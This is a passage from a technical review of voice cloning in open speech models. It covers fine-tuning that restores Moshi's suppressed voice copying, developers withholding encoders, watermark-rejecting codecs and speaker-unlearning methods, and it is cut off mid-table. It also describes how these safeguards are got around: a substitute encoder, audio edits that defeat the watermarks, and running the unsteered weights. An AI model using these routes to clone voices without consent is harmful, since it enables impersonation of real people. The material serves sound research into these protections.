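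$$\cos(v_t,u_1)>\cos(v_t,v_1)$$

Défossez and colleagues left out segments that began in the first 15 seconds, so that Moshi's opening words were not compared with themselves. Of the remaining 10,382 segments, 133 (1.3 per cent) were closer to the other speaker, or slightly more than one per hour of conversation. They conclude that using one consistent voice in the last round is enough to make Moshi keep to it "almost surely".

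This is more than OpenAI published about GPT-4o, but the test can count a cough or a very short reply as a lapse because it lands nearer the wrong reference, even if it doesn't sound like the other person. The test can also miss real failures. Moshi could drift halfway towards the other voice and still be closer to its own. And because the reference is Moshi's own first segment, a conversation in which Moshi used the wrong voice throughout could count as consistent.

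Défossez and colleagues break down the lapse rate by time for segments that began between 20 and 45 seconds into a conversation. The rate falls from 1.6 per cent in the first five seconds of that window to 0.7 per cent in the last five, and they infer that the voice doesn't drift. But if the breakdown uses the same 10,382 segments, it includes all but 331 of them and only about 97 of the 133 lapses. The other 36 or so lapses would then be among the 331 segments that began before 20 seconds or after 45, a rate of about 11 per cent. Défossez and colleagues don't comment on this. Moshi can hold conversations of several minutes, and the breakdown gives no separate figures for the later part of them.

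The test also has no reported baseline from before the last round of training, so it doesn't show how much that round changed. In that round, Kyutai added noise, echo and volume changes to the user's audio. This may help in the conditions that OpenAI linked to some of GPT-4o's incidents, but the consistency results include no separate figures for noisy input.

Like any rate, this one can't show whether the ability is gone. Défossez and colleagues are similarly cautious about another risk, that the model reproduces recordings from its training data. They warn that fine-tuning, which reduced that behaviour, "could potentially be over-ridden".

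Moshi's fixed voice is easy to replace by fine-tuning. Kyutai (2025) announced code that lets users fine-tune Moshi on their own recordings, and gave an example trained on 20 hours of dialogue. But replacing one fixed voice with another doesn't require the model to copy a voice from a sample, so this is little evidence about whether Moshi kept that skill.

### What NVIDIA changed

*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) started from Moshi's weights and kept its architecture. Each training example opens with a short sample of the assistant's voice on the model's own audio channel and a written description of its role on the text channel. The training error counts only the dialogue that follows, in which the assistant has the same voice as the sample. Since the sample sits where the model's own earlier speech would be, the model can copy the voice by continuing the sample.

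Language models wrote the 144,732 dialogues, and text-to-speech systems that can copy voices turned them into 1,840 hours of customer-service calls and 410 hours of questions and answers. The voices came from 26,296 recordings of single speakers. NVIDIA reserved 2,630 of these recordings for testing, which suggests that about 23,700 were left for training. Fine-tuning took six hours on eight A100 chips.

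Roy and colleagues then measured speaker similarity between the sample and the model's replies. Moshi scored 0.10 and PersonaPlex 0.57. They also trained on half and on a quarter of the data, and had GPT-4o rate how well each version answered in customer-service roles.

| Share of the fine-tuning data | Speaker similarity | Customer-service rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (Moshi) | 0.10 | 1.75 |
| 25% | 0.54 | 4.20 |
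| 50% | 0.56 | 4.24 |
| 100% | 0.57 | 4.48 |

NVIDIA's public release scores 0.65, but it was trained on a different mix of data. Roy and colleagues added 1,217 hours of real telephone calls, replaced the real voices in the synthetic dialogues with artificial ones, and used a single text-to-speech system throughout. They credit the higher score to that system, which keeps a speaker's voice more consistent. The release's model card, *PersonaPlex*, lists Moshiko as the starting point.

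NVIDIA was adding a feature to Moshi, whose fixed voice Roy and colleagues describe as a limitation for products such as customer-service agents. They did not test whether Kyutai's training had suppressed voice copying or removed it. On a project page, *NVIDIA PersonaPlex*, they write that fine-tuning "appears to retain" Moshi's conversational skills. They suspect that PersonaPlex can handle topics outside its fine-tuning data, such as a failing reactor on a spaceship, because of what Helium learned from text, but they don't say where the voice copying came from.

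According to Kyutai's *moshika-rl-seamless*, the laboratory has since released further-trained versions of both Moshi, which it had restricted to one voice, and PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA trained to copy voices.

### The case for recovery

According to the recovery account, Moshi learned to continue any voice early in training, the last round of training taught it to use only one voice, and NVIDIA's fine-tuning made the earlier ability available again.

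The speed of the change fits this account. Kyutai's last round went through about 81,000 hours of audio, counting repeats. If each of NVIDIA's training examples held one dialogue, its run went through about 12,000 hours, or 15 per cent as much. NVIDIA's run also got most of its effect from a quarter of its data, so it seems more likely to have changed when the model uses a skill than to have taught it a new one.

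Moshi's training history is better evidence because it concerns the skill itself. NVIDIA put the voice sample on the channel where Moshi had continued many different voices during its second and third training rounds, so the fine-tuned model had to do something very close to what Kyutai had already trained it to do. The text-to-speech model that shares Moshi's first training round also takes its voice from audio at the start of its input, which suggests that this shared round prepares a network well for copying voices.

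An experiment on a different speech model supports the same view. In *Generative Pre-training for Speech with Flow Matching*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2023) trained a network to fill in missing stretches of speech, using 60,000 hours of audiobooks without transcripts. They then fine-tuned it for text-to-speech and compared it with a network of the same design that had skipped the first training. The second network was about as accurate on the words but sounded clearly less like the target speaker. If Moshi is like this model, its early training should matter more for copying a voice than for speaking clearly. But Liu and colleagues never suppressed voice copying and then tried to recover it, so their comparison can't show whether the skill would survive a round of training like Kyutai's last one.

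### The case for fresh learning

PersonaPlex could also have learned to copy voices from NVIDIA's data alone, without using any ability left in Moshi. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018) reports that a system could copy unfamiliar voices only after training on thousands of speakers. NVIDIA had more than 20,000 voice samples, although some may come from the same people.

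*F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, built by training a text model with 1 billion parameters to listen and speak at once in a voice that the user can set. The model had no early speech training from which to recover abilities. Its training data was 2,164 hours of synthetic dialogue, almost the same amount of audio as NVIDIA used for PersonaPlex. Training took two days on four A100 chips, or 192 chip-hours, compared with 48 for PersonaPlex, although PersonaPlex is about seven times as large.

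The comparison is somewhat biased against the recovery account, because F-Actor has an easier task. It receives the voice as a speaker embedding, computed by a separate, pretrained network from five seconds of speech. F-Actor only has to learn to speak in that voice, whereas PersonaPlex has to work out the voice from the audio codes. But F-Actor also had to learn to produce speech, which Moshi could already do. About 2,000 hours of dialogue may therefore be enough to teach a good deal of voice control to a model that never had it.

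### What the flat data curve can and can't show

The first quarter of the data brought 94 per cent of the total gain in speaker similarity, and using all of it added only 0.03. The first quarter also brought 90 per cent of the gain in the customer-service rating. Roy and colleagues say that role adherence improves steadily with more data. It does improve more visibly than speaker similarity, but both scores rise mostly at the start, so this pattern is not specific to voice copying. It might mean that both skills were latent in Moshi, or just that 560 hours of well-chosen dialogue is a lot.

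The smaller training sets also contained nearly as many voices as the full one. A quarter of the dialogues is about 36,000, still more than the number of training voices. If NVIDIA assigned voices at random, nearly four-fifths of them would still have appeared in the assistant's role. Learning to copy voices from scratch seems to depend on training with thousands of speakers. All three runs had that many, so they don't test whether the number of speakers matters.

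The training data may also have limited the score. PersonaPlex learned from synthetic speech that copied the sampled voices imperfectly, and a model trained on such speech will tend to copy voices imperfectly however many hours it gets. The score rose to 0.65 with a more consistent text-to-speech system, which suggests that data quality had been limiting it. If so, the curve is flat because the model had nearly reached the best score its data allowed, which could happen whether it was recovering a skill or learning a new one.

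Roy and colleagues also don't report how long the two smaller runs lasted. If they kept the number of training steps the same, the run on a quarter of the data repeated each dialogue four times as often, and the curve shows how much variety relearning requires rather than how much training. The difficulty of relearning depends on both. Scores taken at intervals during a single run would be more informative than the final scores of three runs.

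### Why Moshi's score of 0.10 is hard to interpret

Moshi's score of 0.10 may have little to do with its abilities, so the rise to 0.57 may not measure the distance between a suppressed skill and a restored one. Roy and colleagues ran the same measurement on three other assistants that don't take a voice sample, and got 0.00 for Gemini, 0.05 for Freeze-Omni and 0.07 for Qwen-2.5-Omni. These are roughly the scores to expect from comparing a fixed voice with a series of unrelated ones, and Moshi's is only a little higher.

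The paper doesn't make clear whether Moshi received the sample. If it didn't, the score of 0.10 measures how closely its usual voice happens to resemble the test voices. If it did, Moshi hadn't been trained to treat the opening audio as a voice to copy, and its last round of training had taught it to use the same voice in every conversation. Either way, the score shows that Moshi doesn't copy voices in normal use, which Kyutai had already made fairly clear.

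A quick first check would be to play the sample on Moshi's own channel without any fine-tuning. A score well above 0.10 would show that the ability was still there. A low score would be ambiguous, because the last round of training could have either suppressed or removed the ability.

### The control run that would decide

The most direct test is to repeat NVIDIA's fine-tuning on a control model that resembles Moshi but never learned to copy voices. One way to build it would be to convert all of Moshi's early training audio into a single voice and train a network of the same design on it. This would teach the network language and the timing of conversation, but would do little to teach it to pick up a speaker's voice from context. Accents and speaking habits might survive the conversion, so the control would probably still learn to copy some features of a speaker.

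Researchers could then give both models the same fine-tuning and measure their similarity to unfamiliar voices during training. If Moshi reached 0.54 long before the control, that would be strong evidence of recovery. If the two rose together, NVIDIA's data would be enough to explain the result. Using Helium as the control would take much less work because it already exists, but the comparison would be weak because Helium would spend much of the run learning to produce speech.

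The full control would require repeating Kyutai's early training, for which the laboratory had a cluster of 1,016 H100 chips. Smaller models could make the comparison feasible, but the result might not hold for a model of Moshi's size. Another option is to fine-tune Moshi on the same number of hours of audio while varying the number of voices. If fine-tuning on a few dozen voices let Moshi copy thousands of others, it would be unlikely to have learned the ability during fine-tuning, at least if the 2018 finding about thousands of speakers still holds for networks like Moshi.

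Kyutai must at some point have had a version of Moshi from just before the last round of training. With little effort, it could test whether that version follows a voice sample, which would show whether the model had a voice-copying ability to suppress. Outsiders can't run this test because the code repository lists only Mimi and the two single-voice models as released.

For now, recovery is the more likely explanation, mainly because of what Moshi's own channel carried in its second and third rounds. Fresh learning remains a serious possibility because of F-Actor. The difference matters less for preventing impersonation than for the science, since a six-hour run produced a voice copier either way. That run also needed an encoder to turn voice samples into codes, and Kyutai had released Mimi's encoder along with the model.

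## MegaTTS3 and Voxtral TTS: voice cloning withheld by leaving out one component

Kyutai published Moshi's encoder, but a developer who wants to release a speech model without voice cloning can withhold the encoder. Users can then make the model speak in any voice the developer has already encoded, but they can't add new ones. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, did this with MegaTTS3 in 2025, and the French company Mistral did it with Voxtral TTS in March 2026.

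### Where MegaTTS3 does its copying

*MegaTTS 3* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two main networks. A codec called WaveVAE represents each second of sound as 25 vectors, and a transformer produces new vectors for a given text.

The researchers trained the transformer on 60,000 hours of audiobooks encoded as vectors. They hid part of each example, and the transformer had to fill it in from the text and the part left visible. The text determines which sounds to produce, and the visible part carries the speaker's timbre, accent and rhythm. To clone a voice, a user supplies an encoded sample in place of the visible part. On a standard English test, the cloned speech scored 0.71 for speaker similarity to the sample, compared with 0.68 for real recordings of the same speakers.

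At each step of generation, the transformer makes three predictions $g$ from its unfinished output $z$. One uses the text $p$ and the encoded voice sample $v$, one uses only the text, and one uses neither. The system combines them as

$$\hat g=\alpha_{v}\,[\,g(z,p,v)-g(z,p,\varnothing)\,]+\alpha_{p}\,[\,g(z,p,\varnothing)-g(z,\varnothing,\varnothing)\,]+g(z,\varnothing,\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ marks a missing input. The first bracket is the difference that the voice sample makes, and $\alpha_v$ amplifies it. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the amplification of both voice and text, similarity fell to 0.43. All of this happens in the transformer, and the encoder's only job is to supply $v$.

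A user can't replace the withheld encoder with just any available one, because a transformer trained on one codec's vectors can't directly use another's. Jiang and colleagues also trained the transformer on vectors from two other codecs, and similarity was lower, at 0.56 and 0.64.

### What ByteDance kept back

ByteDance released MegaTTS3 under a permissive licence but withheld the encoder's weights "for security issues". Users choose from voices the company has already encoded. Researchers who need other voices for their tests can submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and ByteDance publishes the vectors after verifying that the clips are "free from safety issues". It doesn't say what it checks for, or whether that includes the speaker's consent. The check also doesn't limit what the voice is used to say, because anyone can generate speech with the published vectors.

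ByteDance can add a voice by uploading one small file, without training the model further, so the published weights must already contain the ability to copy voices from a sample. Withholding the encoder deprived users of an input but didn't change what the model can do with it. This measure is a kind of blocking, since no training made the behaviour rarer.

Outsiders later published a working substitute for the missing encoder. ByteDance's protection had depended on how hard the encoder was to replace, and the company had published no estimate of how hard it would be.

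Leaving out a component is a stronger barrier than shipping a filter with the weights, because building a replacement is harder than deleting a filter. But once one group builds and releases a replacement, most other users only have to download it. By contrast, people who get around a check on a company's own server don't give everyone else a permanent copy of the model.

### Voxtral TTS

Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) describes a system with three parts: a transformer with 3.4 billion parameters that plans the speech, a smaller one with 390 million that adds acoustic detail, and a codec with 300 million. The codec's encoder and decoder mirror each other, so the encoder probably has about 150 million parameters, less than 4 per cent of the system's total.

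In *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026), the encoder turns a voice sample of 3 to 30 seconds into 12.5 frames per second. Each frame has one token for what is being said and 36 for how it sounds. The large transformer reads the frames, then the text, and produces the token for what is being said in each frame of the new speech. The smaller transformer produces the other 36.

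Mistral explicitly trained Voxtral TTS to clone voices. Each training example contained a voice sample, the transcript of another passage and a recording of that passage, and the training error was calculated only on the recording. A second round of training rewarded speaker similarity among other qualities but changed it by no more than 0.01, so the first round had evidently taught nearly all of the skill.

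The full Voxtral TTS system copies voices well. Its speaker similarity on an English test was 0.786, compared with 0.484 and 0.489 for two models from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices. MegaTTS3's scores come from a different speaker-verification model, so they can't be compared with these. In blind listening tests against one of the ElevenLabs models, Voxtral TTS won 68.4 per cent of the time when both cloned a voice and 58.3 per cent when both used their standard voices.

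People who download the model can't repeat the cloning test. Mistral's model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, says the model has 20 preset voices and directs anyone who wants a different one to the company's online studio. A request that includes a reference recording fails because the public weights lack the encoder, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*. *Voxtral TTS* announces the release of the weights without mentioning the missing encoder.

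The preset voices are also separate from the weights. Mistral's download page, *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, lists a folder of voice embeddings and a single file of weights. The same weights therefore produce different voices depending on which embedding they receive, as in MegaTTS3.

ByteDance cites security, but Mistral gives no safety reason in its announcement or on the model card. Mistral could have had a commercial reason, since Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) reports that the public licence rules out commercial use and that customers can get custom voices only through Mistral's platform. Users can record a voice of their own there, and Mistral mentions no consent check in the announcement. Hosting lets Mistral review requests, but that doesn't mean it does so.

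Mistral went further in October 2026 by launching Voxtral 3 with no model to download, which Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) notes is a first for the range. Companies that want to run it on their own servers have to contact the sales team. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* advertises basic voice cloning and a more faithful version that needs 30 minutes of audio. Mistral's documentation page *Voxtral TTS* has listed the older model as deprecated since October 31.

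### What other developers withheld

In July 2025 Kyutai released a text-to-speech model that takes its voice from a ten-second sample. Kyutai (2025) held back the cloning feature "to prevent abuse" by not releasing the network that turns the sample into an embedding. It says it wants people's voices to be "only cloned consensually". Instead, it offers a collection of ready-made embeddings from research datasets and invites people to donate their voices.

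Microsoft did much the same with a model for long conversations. According to a copy of its model card, *VibeVoice*, the company removed the acoustic tokenizer so that users couldn't create their own voice embeddings. It also made the model insert an audible notice that the speech is artificial.

Other developers release everything. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, recommends the smallest of the voice-cloning Qwen3-TTS models to people who want a voice assistant at home. The model's licence allows commercial use, and its weights take up 2.5 GB. Kyutai no longer withholds cloning from every model. Its later Pocket TTS has 100 million parameters and runs on an ordinary processor, and Kyutai says users who run it locally can clone a voice from any audio sample.

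### The case for withholding

The best argument for leaving out the encoder is that many people who might misuse a voice cloner won't do any engineering to get one. They have to find another tool until somebody publishes a substitute. The developer can also still refuse individual voices, as ByteDance can through its queue. A company that withholds an encoder can publish it later, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

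Withholding the encoder also affects honest users. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc asked ByteDance to publish it, arguing that outside scrutiny makes software more secure and that a missing component holds back research. The research argument is sound, because researchers can't test how the model handles new voices without waiting for ByteDance to encode them. The security argument is weaker, because outside scrutiny helps to find defects that a developer can then repair, whereas voice cloning is a feature that works as intended, and publishing the encoder would give it to everyone.

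A more serious objection is that complete models are available for free. While Qwen3-TTS is available, an impersonator has little reason to struggle with an incomplete model, so withholding an encoder prevents harm mainly when the incomplete model is clearly better than the complete ones, for example in a particular language. A developer could reply that somebody has to stop adding to the supply, but that argument depends on other developers doing the same, and Kyutai moved in the opposite direction.

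### A codec that goes silent on marked recordings

These developers all withheld cloning for every new voice. *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) proposes a narrower measure. The developer publishes the encoder but trains it to reject recordings that carry a watermark, a faint signal that listeners don't notice. People who don't want their voices cloned add the watermark to their recordings before posting them.

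A separate watermark check would be easy to delete from published code, so Zhao and colleagues put the check into the codec's weights. They trained the codec on equal numbers of marked and unmarked recordings $x$, with the target output

$$\hat{x}=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x \text{ is unmarked}\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is marked}\end{cases}$$

where 0 means silence. They then trained an open version of VALL-E on this codec, using only unmarked speech. When someone supplies a marked sample, the speech model should receive the codes for silence and have no voice to copy.

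| Codec | Voice sample | Word errors | Speaker similarity | Listeners' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unmarked | 14.1% | 0.88 | 3.74 |
| Ordinary | Marked | 13.9% | 0.88 | 3.77 |
| Trained to go silent | Unmarked | 15.0% | 0.85 | 3.64 |
| Trained to go silent | Marked | 51.0% | 0.74 | 1.27 |

Ordinary users are little affected, and the speech from marked samples is close to useless. Some information about the voice seems to get through, though, because the similarity score is 0.74, which is well below 0.85 but above the 0.36 that a badly distorted sample produced elsewhere in the same tests.

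An impersonator might edit a recording to damage the watermark. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 kinds of edit and included most of them in the training. Across edited and unedited recordings, the codec distinguished marked recordings from unmarked ones with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It never flagged an unmarked recording as marked, so if the test was evenly balanced, it caught about 79 per cent of the marked recordings. With the three most damaging edits, it caught between none and 19 per cent.

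Zhao and colleagues point out that some edits damage the recording so badly that cloning fails anyway. This is true of two of those three edits. With the third, similarity was 0.81 for marked samples and 0.85 for unmarked ones, so their conclusion that the system still rejects edited recordings is too broad.

Kyutai had also considered watermarking the speech its model produces, but decided against it. Anyone can switch off such a watermark in an open model, and in Kyutai's early experiments commonly used watermarks didn't survive compression by its own codec. Zhao and colleagues, who didn't test Kyutai's codec, got a better result with another neural codec, EnCodec. Their detection accuracy after compression was 93.5 per cent, but only 50.5 per cent when they left edited recordings out of the training.

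Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving the codec alone and training the speech model to reject marked samples, but it still cloned them almost as well as before, with a similarity of 0.87. In the version that works, the protection is entirely in the encoder, and the speech model keeps its full ability to copy any voice that reaches it. Someone could try to bypass the protection by pairing the speech model with a different encoder. Zhao and colleagues argue that adapting the model would take a lot of data and computing power, because their codec's codes differ from an ordinary codec's, but they didn't try it. The existence of a substitute encoder for MegaTTS3 is a reason to test this argument before relying on it.

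The scheme also depends on developers adopting the codec and training their speech models on it, but they gain little from doing so and can still use ordinary codecs. Speakers have to use a watermark that the codec was trained to detect, and Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on only one. Recordings that people posted before they heard of the scheme have no watermark.

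## Text-to-speech models trained to forget particular speakers

Withholding an encoder stops users from copying any new voice. Some people may only want a company's model to stop copying their own voice, while the company wants it to keep copying everyone else's. European and Californian law lets people ask for the removal of their personal data, and *speaker identity unlearning* is an attempt to extend that right to voices by changing a speech model so that it no longer reproduces the voices of listed people.

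### Why retraining without a speaker changes so little

Most of this research uses VoiceBox, a speech model from Meta. Le, Vyas and colleagues (*Voicebox*, 2023) trained it on more than 50,000 hours of speech to fill in missing parts of a recording, using the text and the surrounding audio. As with MegaTTS3, a voice sample can replace the surrounding audio.

The model in the opening section that still copied ten speakers after retraining without them was a VoiceBox. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the task of speaker unlearning in 2025, had trained the original on 50,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. The ten speakers had supplied an average of 20 minutes each, a little over three hours in total. On the same similarity measure, two real recordings of one person score 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people score 0.09. The retrained model still scored 0.687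 because it copies the voice from the sample it is given, so its output was about as close to the samples as another real recording would be.

Retraining without the forgotten speakers is the right standard for speech recognition, because a recogniser should transcribe a forgotten person's speech as accurately as it transcribes any stranger's. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that an outsider could learn from a recogniser's internal activations whether someone was in its training data. The paper's test for such traces scored 60.1 per cent on the original model and 52.7 per cent on a model retrained without five speakers. Its unlearning method brought the score to 52.6 per cent, practically the same as retraining.

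### Training a model to ignore certain voice samples

VoiceBox produces speech by turning random noise into sound in small steps. Let $x$ be a real recording, $x_0$ random noise, and $w_t=(1-t)x_0+tx$ a mixture of the two, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network $v$ sees the mixture, the text $y$ and the visible audio $c$, and predicts the direction from the noise to the recording. Leaving out a very small constant, the training loss is

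$$L_{\text{copy}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,m\odot\big(x-x_0-v(w_t,y,c)\big)\big\|^2$$

where $m$ limits the error to the hidden stretch. The visible audio comes from the same recording as the target, so the network reduces its error by matching the voice.

To make the model forget a person, Kim and colleagues needed a different target, one with the same words and timing in an unrelated voice. Real recordings don't come in such pairs, but the original model can make them. When it receives only text, it speaks in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. Call that speech $\bar x$. The new model receives a sample $c_f$ of the person to be forgotten and has to produce $\bar x$:

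$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,m\odot\big(\bar x-x_0-v(\bar w_t,y,c_f)\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\bar w_t$ is the mixture of noise and $\bar x$. The full loss is $\lambda L_{\text{copy}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{forget}}$, with the first term computed on other speakers. Kim and colleagues call the method *teacher-guided unlearning* because the original model serves as the teacher.

The loss also shows what a perfectly trained model would do. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average target given the inputs. The teacher made $\bar x$ without hearing $c_f$, so the sample says nothing about the target voice, and the best the network can do is ignore it:

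$$v(w,y,c)=\begin{cases}v_0(w,y,\varnothing) & \text{if } c \text{ comes from a forgotten speaker}\\ v_0(w,y,c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $v_0$ is the original network and $\varnothing$ marks the missing sample. The ideal result is the original model with an exception for certain people.

Kim and colleagues wanted the substitute voice to vary between outputs, because someone could reverse a fixed disguise such as a change of pitch. They also tried *sample-guided unlearning*, which uses less computation. It joins a forgotten speaker's recording to another person's and trains the model to produce the second from the first. This method needs no teacher, but the model can fill gaps using the audio on only one side, whereas VoiceBox normally uses both sides.

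### Results on VoiceBox

Kim and colleagues compared these methods with several existing ones. The other speakers in their results come from a separate test collection, so they weren't in the model's training data either.

| Method | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word errors, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
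| Further training on the others | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Pushing outputs away from the original's | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

The fifth method gets nearly half its words wrong, because the model learned to output noise when given samples of the forgotten speakers' voices. It looks almost as good as teacher-guided unlearning if judged only by similarity to those speakers. Gradient ascent damaged both groups of voices about equally.

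Teacher-guided unlearning reduced the forgotten speakers' similarity scores to the range for two different people and lowered the other speakers' scores by less than 3 per cent. In a listening test with 25 people, the forgotten speakers' similarity rating fell from 4.44 to 1.28 on a five-point scale. Results were nearly the same whether one, three or ten speakers were forgotten. Forgetting ten took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 to train the original model.

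The method also worked on a speaker who was not in the training data. Similarity to that speaker fell from 0.678 to 0.186, while similarity for other voices stayed at 0.630.

### A score for randomness

A model could pass the similarity test by giving every forgotten speaker the same substitute voice. To check for this, Kim and colleagues devised a score called spk-ZRF. For each test item $i$, let $a_i$ be the voice embedding of the unlearned model's speech when it receives a forgotten speaker's sample, and $b_i$ that of the original model's speech with no sample. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns each embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the results are:

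$$\text{spk-ZRF}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\sigma(a_i),\sigma(b_i)\big)$$

Teacher-guided unlearning scored 0.871 on the forgotten speakers, compared with 0.846 for the original model and 0.810 for the method that produced noise. Kim and colleagues interpret a higher score as more random behaviour.

The score is an imperfect measure of how random the voices are. For small differences, the divergence behaves like a squared distance, and the point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of random voices is their mean. A model that always answered in one average-sounding voice could therefore score higher than a model whose voices were random. A plot of the embeddings for eight forgotten speakers gives better evidence, since the outputs mix together regardless of who supplied the sample.

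### Steering a model while it speaks

In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) tested the same methods on F5-TTS, a newer open model trained on more varied speech. They ran teacher-guided unlearning with Kim and colleagues' released code. After 430 hours of training on two graphics cards, similarity to ten forgotten speakers had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510, and similarity to other voices had also fallen, from 0.678 to 0.549. The sample-guided method lowered similarity to 0.106 for the forgotten speakers but also to 0.290 for other voices, so the model had largely stopped copying anyone.

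Their comparison shows that the VoiceBox result may not carry over to other systems without further work, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the model, its training data or the settings they chose when adapting the code.

Lee and colleagues propose leaving the weights alone and changing the model's activations as it speaks. Their method, TruS, first runs the model on samples from 30 people who haven't objected, and averages the activations at each layer and step into a reference point $P$. When the model then receives a sample from someone who has opted out, its activation $X$ differs from that average in a direction that should reflect what is distinctive about the person:

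$$S=\frac{X-P}{\|X-P\|}$$

TruS subtracts the part of the activation that lies along this direction:

$$\bar X=X-\alpha\,(X\cdot S)\,S$$

With $\alpha=1$, nothing would remain along $S$. Lee and colleagues use 1.2, which leaves a weak component pointing the opposite way. They apply the change only at layers and steps where the person's activations differ enough from the average.

Without any training, the method reduced similarity to the ten speakers to 0.477, slightly lower than teacher-guided unlearning had achieved, and did not increase the word error rate. For ten people outside the training data, it reduced similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, but the word error rate rose from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. In a separate test on emotional speech, the method preserved the sample's emotion almost completely.

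A score of 0.477 is still far above that of an unrelated voice, if the sample-guided model's 0.106 is a rough guide to what unrelated voices score. (These scores can't be compared with those from the VoiceBox tests, which used a different speaker-verification model.) Steering every layer instead of selected ones lowered the score only to 0.462, so the remaining resemblance probably isn't due to steering too few layers.

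*Decodability Is Not Controllability* (2026) suggests one possible reason. In its experiments on another speech model, a probe could read the speaker's identity at every depth, but pushing the activations towards a different speaker worked mainly at early positions in the reference audio. A layer can thus contain readable information about a voice without being a good place to change it. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments used a different model and tried to produce a chosen voice rather than hide one.

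TruS is closer to blocking than to unlearning, since anyone with the unchanged weights can run them without the steering. A company using TruS also has to keep voice embeddings from everyone who has opted out and check each request against them. Lee and colleagues applied the steering only to opted-out speakers and reported the original model's scores for everyone else, which assumes that this check never makes a mistake.

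### One speaker, fifteen speakers and a hundred

A company with many customers could receive many requests to forget speakers. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tested forgetting 1, 15 and 100 speakers in StyleTTS2. They retrained only the part that generates a description of the speaking style to respond to a forgotten speaker's sample with the style of a random other person. In one variant, the target style came from the original model, as in teacher-guided unlearning. In the encoder-guided variant, it came directly from the network that extracts the style from a recording, and a further variant added a penalty for staying close to any forgotten voice.

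The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures how well each method separates retained speakers from forgotten ones. It is the chance that a random output for a retained speaker resembles that speaker's sample more closely than a random output for a forgotten speaker resembles its own. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

| Method | 1 speaker | 15 speakers | 100 speakers |
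|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Encoder-guided with penalty | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Original model with a perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The last row shows a hypothetical filter that identifies every listed person without error and replaces their voice sample with someone else's. As the list gets longer, the filter's score barely changes, while every trained method gets worse.

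The 0.95 score for one speaker is less impressive than it looks. A perfect filter that substitutes another real person's voice scores 0.90. The trained model beat it with an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.63 for the substitutes. But the model's speech for the forgotten speaker had also become worse. Word errors rose from 2.7 to 7.9 per cent, and an automatic naturalness rating fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Some of the extra separation probably comes from speech so damaged that it doesn't sound like anyone.

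With a hundred speakers to forget, the teacher-guided version scored 0.79 for retained voices and 0.78 for forgotten ones, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 in the original model. It was slightly worse at copying every voice, with almost no difference between the two groups. Lertpetchpun and colleagues think that forgotten and retained voices overlap more in the model's internal space as the number of speakers to forget grows.

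They also report worst-case resemblance, the similarity between each output and the closest *other* person on the list. It stays high, at 0.91 for most methods with 15 speakers and about 0.94 with 100, and they regard this as an unsolved leak. But the untouched model and the perfect filter have the same scores. Almost any voice will resemble someone's on a list of a hundred people, so a high score is little evidence that unlearning has failed.

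Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that speakers in the training data were somewhat harder to suppress than speakers outside it. With 15 speakers, the best AUC was 0.77 for those in the training data and 0.81 for those outside it. This fits their view that the model represents familiar voices more strongly, although the speakers came from different collections and the study included no listening test.

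### When the next request undoes the last

Requests to be forgotten arrive one at a time. If a company waits to process them together, or repeats the whole procedure for the full list whenever someone joins it, it has to keep recordings of people who asked for theirs to be deleted. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, call this the data retention paradox. They tested processing each request as it comes and then deleting the recordings.

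The researchers started with VoiceBox and teacher-guided unlearning, which reduced the similarity between the model's speech and the first speaker's voice from 0.721 to 0.164. When they then applied the method to a second speaker, similarity to the first rose again to 0.612. To interpret these scores, they compared 200 pairs of real recordings. Apart from outliers, recordings of different people scored at most 0.32 and recordings of the same person at least 0.46. The first speaker's voice was therefore recognisable again, although the second round of training had included none of that person's recordings.

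| Method | First speaker, after request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | Other voices, after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
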